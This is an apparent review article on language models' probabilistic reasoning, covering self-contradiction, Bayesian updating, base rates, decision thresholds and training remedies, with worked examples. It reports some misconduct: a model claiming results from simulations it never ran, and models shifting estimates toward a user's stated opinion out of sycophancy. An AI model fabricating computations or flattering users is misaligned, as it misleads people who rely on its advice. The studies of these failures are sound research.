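GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average, which is good enough for nearly any personal decision. The persistent part was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was trivially small for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model. For example, GLM and Gemini look very different in the persistent column, but their margins of error overlap. The seven models tested do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

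Every model was close to exact on the simpler items that stated all the numbers. Errors were larger on compound claims, which are true only if several linked statements are all true, and larger still when the prompt replaced numbers with phrases such as "almost always correct". On that hardest group, the average residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A residual of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. The hardest items are also the most realistic, because most people describe their plans in such phrases.

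### Which way the errors point

If a model overrates conjunctions, its direct answer for a compound claim should be higher than the claim's parts imply. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher on compound claims with stated numbers (+0.22), as did DeepSeek's on those in words (+0.19). Gemini's tended to be lower on compound claims in words (−0.32). No standard correction, such as marking down every chatbot's estimate for a multi-step plan, would therefore work for all of them. Even within a model, the errors varied so much between items that a fixed adjustment would help little.

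A positive lean also doesn't show whether the direct answer or the figure rebuilt from its parts is wrong. Where Haiku and DeepSeek contradicted themselves badly, their direct answers were on average closer to the truth than the rebuilt figures, so they may have underrated the parts rather than overrated the whole. Gemini's direct answer was usually the less accurate of the two. None of this is the Linda error in the strict sense, since a model can have a large residual without ever rating "A and B" as more likely than A.

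Neither breaking the problem into steps nor thinking for longer reliably helped. Combining a model's own estimates of the parts gave a figure closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The two most consistent models also reasoned the least, at 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Many other differences between companies could affect that comparison, but Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model, and the wording that drew more reasoning did not produce more consistent answers.

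A large residual is still a useful warning, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with residuals below 0.1, depending on the model.

In the study, DeepSeek and GLM each misjudged the effect of a choice once, though both gave correct answers for all the parts. A table listed 300 batteries from two production lines, and technicians had chosen slow charging mostly for batteries from the line that lasted longer anyway. Asked for the chance that a battery would last if charged slowly, whichever line it came from, DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among batteries that had been charged slowly. The right answer is 60.5%, which weights the two lines by their shares of all the batteries. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. This could also happen when someone asks whether to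 take a course, because the people who took it may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

Potash's compound claims are the closest these studies come to a plan with several steps, but they concern matters such as which company publishes an author. The items give the model records to work from and involve no decisions. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how models handle a yearly risk over 20 years of home ownership, or a series of steps that a user hopes will work out.

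### When the parts are better than the whole

Breaking a question down worked better when models had to draw on general knowledge about groups of people. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a population into subgroups, asked frontier models about each one, and combined the answers using the law of total probability. The combined figures often disagreed with the same models' answers about the whole population. When the models answered as members of the groups, the combined figures were also often closer to data from real people than the direct answers were, a pattern they call the *macro fallacy*.

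The apparent conflict with Potash's result comes from a difference in the tasks. Potash's prompts contained the evidence needed for the answer, so a capable model could calculate it directly, and splitting the problem added steps where it could make a mistake. Wolf and colleagues' models had to draw on what they had learned about groups of people, and may have learned more about 30-year-old renters than about adults in general. If so, a user who wants the chance that a new restaurant survives five years may get a better estimate by asking about cafés, takeaways and fine dining separately and taking a weighted average of the answers. Neither study tested this kind of advice.

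A model's estimates for the parts of something may not add up to its estimate for the whole. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models in November for the populations of 30 census areas in Cook County, Illinois, and of the smaller blocks that make up each one. The sum of the block estimates differed from the model's own estimate for the area by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7, whereas random variation between runs would produce a difference of about 5% or 6%. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more reasoning effort didn't reduce the gap.

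These are head counts rather than probabilities, but the cause resembles the pull that Zhu and Griffiths found. When a model is unsure about a block, it guesses something near the typical size. That is sensible for one block, but five such guesses add up to too much if the blocks are small. In areas with five blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol's total was 33% above its figure for the whole area, and in areas with two it was about right. Similarly, if someone asks a chatbot to estimate the cost of a house move item by item, the total could be too high when the list is long.

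Asking for the area and all its blocks in one prompt made the numbers add up, but usually made the block estimates less accurate. Averaging the direct area estimate with the sum of the block estimates worked better. It brought the area estimates closer to the census in every setting that Shah and colleagues tried. A user can do something similar with a plan by asking in one conversation for the chance that the whole plan succeeds, and in another for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeed. If the estimate for the whole plan is 55% and the steps multiply to 30%, Potash's results give no general reason to trust one over the other, and the user can look for the step whose estimate is closest to a guess.

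## Updating a chance on a base rate and new evidence

The chance of each step in a plan is an estimate, and it should change when there is new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and anyone can derive the rule by counting people.

Suppose 1,000 people without symptoms take a screening test for an illness that 1% of them have. The test's *sensitivity*, the share of ill people who test positive, is 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of healthy people who test positive, is 9%.

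- 10 of the 1,000 are ill, and 9 of them test positive.
- 990 are healthy, and about 89 of them test positive.

About 98 people therefore test positive, and 9 of them are ill. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the illness, nine times the chance before the test, but is still probably healthy. About 902 people test negative, and 1 of them is ill, a chance of 0.1%.

Written as a formula, the same count is

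P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) ÷ P(positive)

where P(positive) comes from the law of total probability: 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.098. Statisticians call the base rate, P(ill), the *prior*, and doctors call it the *pre-test probability*. The updated chance is the *posterior*.

A shorter version uses odds, the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

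The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90% ÷ 9% = 10, so a positive test raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 10:99, which is again a 9% chance (10 out of 109). In a group where 10% are ill, the same result raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a 53% chance. A second positive test would multiply the odds by ten again and raise the chance from 9% to about 50%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If something in the person's blood caused a false positive on the first test, it will probably cause another on the second.

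The rule also shows how much weight to give the founder's remark that a large company is interested in the start-up. Suppose 20% of comparable start-ups find a buyer within four years, and founders make such remarks in 60% of cases where a sale follows and 30% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:4 to 2:4 and the chance of a sale rises to 33%. Moving had the higher expected value if that chance was above about 22%, so the remark reverses the recommendation. But if founders make such remarks in 50% of cases where no sale follows, the chance rises only to 23%, and the remark is very weak evidence.

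### What can go wrong, and how often doctors get it right

The best-known mistake is base-rate neglect. A user who has tested positive for an illness says that 1% of people have it and that the test catches 90% of cases, and the adviser replies that the user is 90% likely to be ill. The adviser has confused P(positive | ill) with P(ill | positive).

An adviser that calculates perfectly from stated numbers can still fail a user who writes only "I tested positive and the test is 90% accurate", because it must supply the missing base rate or ask for the facts that would determine it. It may take the base rate from the wrong group, such as adults without symptoms when the user has a fever and an infected partner. Its estimate of the user's chance of infection would then be far too low, even with correct arithmetic.

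Clinicians provide a human baseline. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave surgeons eight scenarios about tests and treatments, each with four possible answers ranging from one that ignored the prior to one that updated it fully. The surgeons chose the fully Bayesian answer 29% of the time and the completely non-Bayesian one 9% of the time, and none chose the fully Bayesian answer in all eight scenarios. In a case about the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, only 11% gave a low prior its proper weight against a positive scan.

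Most of these surgeons had over 15 years of experience and worked in academic practice, and the better answers used more probabilistic language, which may have made them easier to pick out. Surgeons in general probably do worse than this group. However, Parisien and colleagues acknowledge that some departures from Bayes' rule may reflect habits that are sensible in particular situations, though they class the scaphoid answers as plain base-rate neglect.

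### When the question supplies every number

In 2024, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, according to *CogBias* (2026). Reasoning mode has since changed this, at least for problems that state all the numbers.

The clearest evidence comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), which used invented protein families with made-up names so that models could not draw on prior knowledge. The prompt gave the starting probability of each of eight protein classes and the exact probability of every measurement for each class. After each of six experiments, the model had to state a new probability for every class. The task has the same structure as the screening example, but with eight possible illnesses and six tests, and the researchers could calculate the correct posterior at each step.

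With reasoning mode off, five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6, ended at least 30% less successful than an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. A patient with such an adviser would hear the right diagnosis but get a wrong estimate of how likely it is, and the decision to treat depends on that estimate.

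With reasoning mode on, the three models that offered it came close to the exact posterior however many experiments they were given, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The models also tended to use thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

Filbry and colleagues then built a harder version in which no formula gives the posterior, so the practical method is to simulate many random cases on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run or made approximations that were too crude. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. Anyone who relies on a chatbot's simulation of their retirement savings should therefore check that the chatbot ran code.

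Questions that leave part of the calculation implicit are less secure. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, asked about a woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys. The woman has a 50% chance of having inherited it, but she also has three unaffected sons. Take 800 such women, each with three sons:

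- 400 are carriers. Each son of a carrier has a 50% chance of being unaffected, so about 50 of these women have three unaffected sons.
- 400 are not carriers, and all of them have three unaffected sons (ignoring new mutations).

That makes 50 carriers among 450 women, so the chance is one in nine, or 11%.

In February 2026 the team gave 100 multiple-choice questions, in English and in Turkish, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all with reasoning mode on. The models answered 97.7% correctly. They got the question about the carrier wrong in five of its ten runs, choosing the same wrong option each time.

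Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues conclude that the errors cluster in multistep Bayesian reasoning, but that rests on one question, which accounts for 5 of the 23 errors, and models did equally badly on a question about the smallest human chromosome. Unlike the protein task, whose prompt listed every likelihood, the Bayesian question required a model to realise that each healthy son is evidence and work out how strong that evidence is, which may be where it failed. Because models shared the same wrong answer, two chatbots agreeing on a risk is also weaker confirmation than it looks.

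Models that reason before answering now rarely ignore a stated base rate, though a user who gets a quick reply from a model in its fast mode may still see this error. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer or larger than the models Filbry and colleagues tested, so they should do at least as well on problems of this type.

### When nobody mentions a base rate

Few people who ask about a symptom know how common the possible illnesses are, so the model has to supply the pre-test probability from its training. The evidence on how well models do this is much less encouraging, though also older.

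In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure. They turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, how likely each condition was. They did this in two ways, by asking for a percentage and by asking a yes-or-no question and reading off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word.

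Neither method distinguished patients who had the condition from those who didn't. Across all pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, the patient with it got the higher score about half the time (49.9% for next-word probabilities and 50.9% for stated percentages), no better than chance. The next-word probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, however ill the patient was.

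A next-word probability measures how text of this kind tends to continue, and it depends on the wording of the question and the labels on the answers as well as the patient's condition. It need not match the share of similar patients who turn out to be ill. The percentages the models stated were no more trustworthy. For heart failure, Llama's stated percentages were off by 77 points on average, so it must have been giving typical patients a chance of nearly 90% when the true share was 11%. Adding each patient's sex to the text cut that error to one point. But giving every patient 11% would score just as well without distinguishing patients who have heart failure from those who don't.

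A conventional statistical program trained on the same records did better than the language models on all three conditions. A program trained on the language models' internal representations of the text also did better, and for sepsis it came close to the one trained on the raw records. The representations therefore contained much of the relevant information, but the models did not turn it into a sensible probability. Both language models are several generations old, and neither had a reasoning mode. Gao and colleagues also cite work in which GPT-4 had some advantage over clinicians in estimating pre-test probabilities, although it still performed poorly overall.

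Newer models also judge vague evidence differently from people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, wrote 210 short inferences that are likely or unlikely rather than certain, and had 25 to 30 people rate each one. People's ratings were graded and varied, and none of the eight reasoning models tested reproduced that pattern. The human ratings are not a correct answer, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But reasoning mode, which made answers nearly exact when the prompt stated the numbers, didn't lead models to the judgements people make when the prompt gave no numbers.

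An adviser can also ask for a base rate, or for the facts that determine one. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates gathering evidence from combining it, and finds that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models combined evidence but only modestly improved how well they gathered it. A model may therefore weigh a positive test well but never ask whether the user had symptoms. Users can compensate by volunteering their age, their symptoms and the reason they took the test.

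### Which group the base rate comes from

Everyone belongs to many groups, each with a different base rate. The same cough suggests different illnesses to a doctor in a village surgery and to one in a specialist lung clinic.

Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested whether a model adjusts in the same way. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. The right answer was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that the cases came from a quiz, in which rare diseases come up more often than usual, and fell to 59.9% when they described a patient at a primary care clinic instead. In one case, the model first suggested a common pelvic infection, then correctly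 named a rare bacterial one when told about the quiz.

The model seems to have responded correctly to the primary care prompt, because common diseases are the better guess in primary care and the prompt gave it the wrong reference class. This is a simpler reading than the researchers' comparison of the prompt to poisoning a model with false data. The test doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the right class unaided, because the quiz prompt stated which kinds of disease to expect. A user who describes a headache usually gives no such help, and a model that relies on published case reports could overestimate the rare causes.

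Base rates about groups of people raise the further question of whether to use them at all. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) took a set of 2019 experiments on people and repeated them on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Both models rated the man as more likely to be the doctor, with typical estimates of 73% (GPT-4o) and 67% (Claude). They raised or lowered these estimates sensibly when told that the man or the woman had performed surgery.

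In a later experiment, the models first made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People had typically given scores of 3 to 4, while GPT-4o gave 2 on all four measures and Claude gave 1. In a separate test, the models could allocate a small imaginary sum. Claude typically gave nothing to a Person X who used the base rate and 15 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both.

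Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemned a kind of reasoning they had just used. The two researchers consider the objection that a model may simply infer that Person X is prejudiced. They reply that the model had made an equivalent judgement about the pilot in the same session.

The paper's data suggest a stronger objection. In 99% to 100% of trials in the hospital experiment, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurse performs surgery, any man or woman who has performed it is certainly a doctor, whatever the base rate, and Person X is wrong. The low marks for accuracy therefore follow from the models' own estimates.

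The objection doesn't fully explain the models' harsh ratings, because being wrong about probabilities is a poor reason for the lowest possible mark on fairness. The models were also just as harsh when Person X made the same claim about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while people were more lenient about those jobs. Plenty of people who pour concrete are not construction workers, so the base rate should still count for something. The researchers did not ask the models for their own estimates in these cases, so the inconsistency is likely, though not proven.

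People disagree about when to apply a group's base rate to an individual. The argument for it is that if two groups differ and nothing else is known, a guess that ignores the difference will be wrong more often. One argument against it is that the same people bear the mistakes. If everyone guesses "nurse" for women, women doctors are misjudged every time and can do nothing to avoid it. The base rate may also result from past exclusion, and employers who act on it help preserve it. Few people mind when a doctor uses a patient's sex to judge the risk of breast cancer, because the patient benefits. But in many countries, an employer who uses an applicant's sex to guess how long they will stay breaks the law, even if the statistic is true.

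A woman deciding whether to train as a pilot might hear that few pilots are women. That figure partly reflects how few women apply, so it is weak evidence about her own chances. The useful reference class is people who started the training with qualifications like hers. This objection to the group figure is statistical, so an adviser can raise it without taking a view on fairness.

### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

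Most people reveal the facts of their case a few at a time. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured how models' estimates change from one message to the next. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They read each model's probabilities directly from the answer options, so no model reasoned before answering.

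The simplest test used a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct chance of heads on the next flip is

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

so eight heads in ten flips gives 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. The models moved in the right direction. Smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, whereas larger ones often overshot and became nearly certain when the evidence was only lopsided. In advice, overshooting would mean treating two bad interviews as proof that a career is over.

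In another test, the models read a simulated patient's symptoms as they came in and judged how urgent the case was. Some patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. Larger models were better at recognising whether a patient was exaggerating or downplaying, but they didn't reliably correct for it, and they tended to push moderately urgent cases towards one extreme or the other. The models' judgements were worse when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same information.

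Samanta and colleagues tested models on posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models that chatted with the poster sided with them more than models that only read the post. Models could show the same bias toward a user who describes a dispute with an employer and then asks how likely they are to win a claim.

All seven models are from the 2024 generation, and BayesBench did not test reasoning mode, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten pieces of evidence in a version of twenty questions.

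Models also contradict themselves more often when related questions are asked in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the chances of related events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules of probability, for example by giving 60% to one outcome and 50% to its only alternative. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A user who comes back a week later with new test results would therefore do better to return to the old conversation or paste in the earlier estimate and the facts behind it.

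### When the evidence is the user's opinion

A user's opinion is evidence if the user would be less likely to hold it if it were false. The right weight is again a likelihood ratio. Someone who has worked with the start-up's founders and expects a sale may have useful information. Someone who badly wants the job would probably expect a sale whether or not one was likely, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly change.

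Earlier tests of sycophancy counted any shift towards the user as a fault. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable shifts from flattery. They asked models for the chance of an outcome given some evidence, then asked again after adding an opinion that the outcome would happen. The opinion came either from a person with a random first name or from the user ("I believe"). If a model treats both opinions as information, they should shift its estimate by roughly the same amount, and any extra shift for the user is sycophancy. The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given country.

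The shifts below are in log-odds, where a shift of 0.40 takes 50% to 60% and a shift of 1.16 takes it to 76%.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 (could be chance) | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 (could be chance) | +1.16 |

Llama's answers shifted toward the user's view but not the stranger's. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted a good deal toward both, and slightly more toward the user's. Haiku's answers barely moved. On this measure the two commercial models were only slightly sycophantic, with effects of under two percentage points from a starting point of 50%.

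The comparison works well for these tasks, where the user has no more access to the facts than the stranger does. It would work less well for personal advice, because people usually know more than a stranger about their own workplace, body or finances, so an adviser should give their opinion more weight.

Atwell and colleagues also found a larger error that models make even when the user gives no opinion. They asked each model for its prior and for how likely the evidence was if the outcome was true and if it was false. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior from those numbers and compared it with the posterior the model stated. The typical gap was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Haiku 4.5. A user's opinion widened the gap when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and happened to narrow it when the model had underreacted.

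### What training repairs

Atwell and colleagues tried to fix the smallest Llama by *fine-tuning* it (training it further) on those of its own answers that came closest to obeying Bayes' rule. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mostly stopped favouring the user but was now shifting towards strangers' opinions too. A second method, which rewarded the more Bayesian of two answers, cut the extra shift only to 0.41 but made the model less suggestible overall.

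Another option is to train a model on better answers than its own. Qiu and colleagues used the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the benefits seemed to carry over to other tasks, according to Atwell and colleagues. Each prediction carries more information than a true outcome. The model learns only "healthy" from a healthy person's positive test, so it needs many cases to arrive at 9%, whereas the ideal reasoner answers 9% every time.

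In *DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model reads a weaker model's incorrect working and writes a new problem that targets the mistake. In the paper's example, the weaker model compares how well two explanations fit the evidence but ignores how common each one is. The stronger model then writes a problem in which one explanation is extremely rare, which makes the error obvious. The paper evaluates the method on general mathematics tests, which provide little evidence about base-rate neglect specifically.

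Training of this kind improves how a model combines a prior with evidence, and running code removes most arithmetic errors. But the start-up's 20% base rate still has to come from records of comparable firms, and any error in it will affect the result even if the model updates correctly.

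## Going from a probability to a recommendation

An adviser that has correctly updated a probability still has to compare it with the decision threshold, which depends on how bad it would be to act unnecessarily and how bad it would be to hold off when action was needed.

### Deriving the threshold

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use the example of a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. The university can offer academic support. Support that the student didn't need costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the chance of dropping out is p, then

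- offering support costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, because the money is wasted only if the student would have stayed anyway;
- holding off costs 1,000 × p on average.

These are equal when p = 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. Above that chance, support is the cheaper choice. The general rule is

threshold = cost of a needless action ÷ (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed one)

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a missed action is compared with a needless one. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed action is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and if it is 19 times as bad, 5%. In the job offer, the two costs are 60,000 and 840,000, a ratio of 1 to 14, which gives the break-even chance of 6.7% found earlier.

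Each cost is how much worse a choice turns out than the better choice in the same circumstances, and people can easily get this wrong. The 1,000 in the student example assumes that support always prevents the dropout. If it worked only half the time, the cost of holding off would be much lower, and the threshold would double to about 18%. An adviser that weighs "the cost of dropping out" against "the cost of support" without asking whether the support works will recommend it too often. The costs can also be measured in utility instead of money, to account for a person's attitude to risk.

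### Two ways to lose the same amount

*Regret* is the expected loss from the chosen option minus the expected loss from the best option. Suppose the student's true chance of dropping out is 15%. Offering support has an expected loss of 85 (0.85 × 100) and holding off has an expected loss of 150 (0.15 × 1,000), so an adviser who recommends holding off has a regret of 65.

That figure alone doesn't show what went wrong. Sun and colleagues split it into two parts by asking what the model should have done if its own stated probability were right. *Belief loss* is the regret of that implied action, worked out with the true chance. The *optimisation residual* is whatever the model's actual choice adds to it or takes away. Here are four advisers facing the same student:

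| Stated chance | Recommendation | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | hold off | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 15% | hold off | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 5% | offer support | 65 | −65 | 0 |
| 40% | offer support | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model estimates 5% and recommends holding off, it has weighed the costs correctly but started from a bad estimate, so it needs better evidence or better updating. If it makes the same recommendation with an estimate of 15%, the estimate is correct and the mistake is in how it weighed the costs, which more medical or financial knowledge wouldn't fix.

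The other two rows show the limits of the method. An adviser that states 5% and recommends support gives good advice that its own number doesn't support. It may have used a better estimate when choosing than the one it reported, or it may have been lucky. The adviser that states 40% is further from the truth than any other in the table, but its belief loss is zero because 40% and 15% are on the same side of the threshold. Belief loss therefore measures only errors that change the decision. A user who applies the 40% to another choice could still be harmed by the error.

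### Where current models lose

Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and described a new case. They asked for the chance of a positive outcome and, in a separate conversation, for a decision under stated costs. Nine pairs of costs set the decision threshold from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true chance.

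With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 on medium reasoning had zero regret at every threshold, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high. Regret appeared with three features and grew with five. To compare problems with different costs, regret is divided by the largest possible loss, which would turn the 65 above into 0.065. GPT-5.5's regret was 0.005 with three features, all of it belief loss, and 0.021 with five, about four-fifths of it belief loss.

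Even this small loss may reflect the test more than the model. In the generated data, the chance depended only on how many features were present, and the prompt did not mention that rule. A model could sensibly use only the past cases that matched the new one exactly, which would give a somewhat different answer. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the exact matches instead, GPT-5.5's regret fell to about zero at both sizes. On average across models, it fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five. So the growth in belief loss as cases get harder is partly due to a disagreement about how to infer the chance, and the table alone isn't enough to decide which method is right.

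Misapplying the costs is a clearer fault, and it mostly affects models answering without reasoning mode. GPT-5.5's regret with three features was 0.029 without reasoning, and about three-quarters of that was optimisation residual. Its decisions agreed with its own stated probabilities 87.0% of the time, against 98.4% with medium reasoning. The researchers then removed the evidence and put the probability in the prompt, so the model only had to apply the costs. Its decisions agreed with the supplied probability 100% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without, although the researchers can't rule out that some of the disagreements came from the model using a different probability.

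As the threshold for acting rises, a consistent decision-maker switches only once, from acting to holding off. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 switched back and forth in 10% to 18% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 in 29% to 56%. A user could therefore be advised to act when a needless action would do more harm and to hold off when it would do less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did as well without reasoning as with it.

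All these models predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which should do at least as well.

### Paying for help that can only lose

An error in applying costs is easiest to prove when no probability could justify the choice. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case. A model could answer a multiple-choice question itself or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point either way, but consulting incurred a fee plus a charge for waiting. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5 or less even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0.

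All seven open-weight models still consulted the expert, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Introducing a small waiting charge raised consultation by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of them. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no charges, should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 points, but it changed by between −4 and +6.

In a separate task with no quiz questions, all seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the charge, they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. When the prompt stated the expected score of each option, they chose the better action on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. The step they were missing was the subtraction needed to compare the options using the accuracies and the charge.

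The models were small to medium in size, had reasoning mode off and had to answer with a single digit, so these rates are weak evidence of how a chatbot that reasons before answering would behave. But other models had the problem too. In a wider check of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, 28 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time at the highest charge, and 16 did so more than half the time.

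One possible explanation is that training has taught models that asking for help is good behaviour, and a few lines of scoring rules don't override the habit. If so, this would matter for personal advice. "Consult a solicitor" is sensible when a house is at stake but a poor recommendation for a disputed bill of 80, and a model that has learned it as a safe response may give it in both cases. You et al. did not test advice to users, so this is a guess.

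### When the stakes change the estimate

The damage a flood would do doesn't affect how likely it is, so a model's estimate should stay the same when a user mentions what is at stake. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, using 200 cases from 20 domains including finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. They first asked for the probability alone. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence plus a decision, and asked for the probability and the choice together. They used five pairs of costs and presented them in eight ways, including as an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet and a trade.

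When the models answered directly, their estimates typically shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond the *noise floor*, which is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. In the student example, a shift of that size could raise a 5% estimate to over 20%, well past the threshold. Prompting the models to reason in steps did not reliably prevent this, with shifts of 10 to 27 points.

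An adviser that raises its estimate of a dangerous outcome's probability out of caution counts the stakes twice, because the threshold for acting is already lower when the stakes are high. The user also loses an honest estimate that they could have weighed for themselves.

When models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Reasoning in steps helped much more here, cutting that share to 5–8% for the three models that used it best.

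Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked at how closely stronger models follow a threshold. Their cases included patients who might need screening for chronic kidney disease, at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. They expressed each threshold in three ways that lead to the same choice for anyone who goes by averages. For 10%, the prompt asked the model

- to screen if the chance of disease was at least 10%;
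- to treat a missed case as nine times as costly as a needless screening;
- or to accept or decline a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not.

The researchers then worked out the probability at which each model switched from one choice to the other. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, switched close to the instructed threshold, and the wording made little difference. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from the threshold and were more affected by the wording, often recommending action only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. That could be a form of risk aversion, but it would still be a fault in a model advising a patient on screening.

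### Training models to decide better

The obvious remedy for bad recommendations is to train models to estimate probabilities more accurately. Sun and colleagues found that this often isn't enough. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers, on three tasks: tables of generated data, hail warnings, and clinical notes about respiratory infections. They compared four kinds of reward. For hail warnings, the changes in regret were as follows, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

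| What training rewarded | Belief loss | Total regret, decision in a separate conversation | Total regret, decision after stating the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each on half of the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that follow from them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

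Rewarding accurate probabilities removed a lot of belief loss, but barely improved decisions that the model made in a separate conversation. In the student example, the adviser states 5% before training and holds off, and its belief causes a loss of 65. After training it states 15%, which is exactly right, but still holds off. The same loss of 65 now comes from its choice, so the student is no better off. When the model could see the probability it had stated, most of the gain in accuracy did carry over to the decision.

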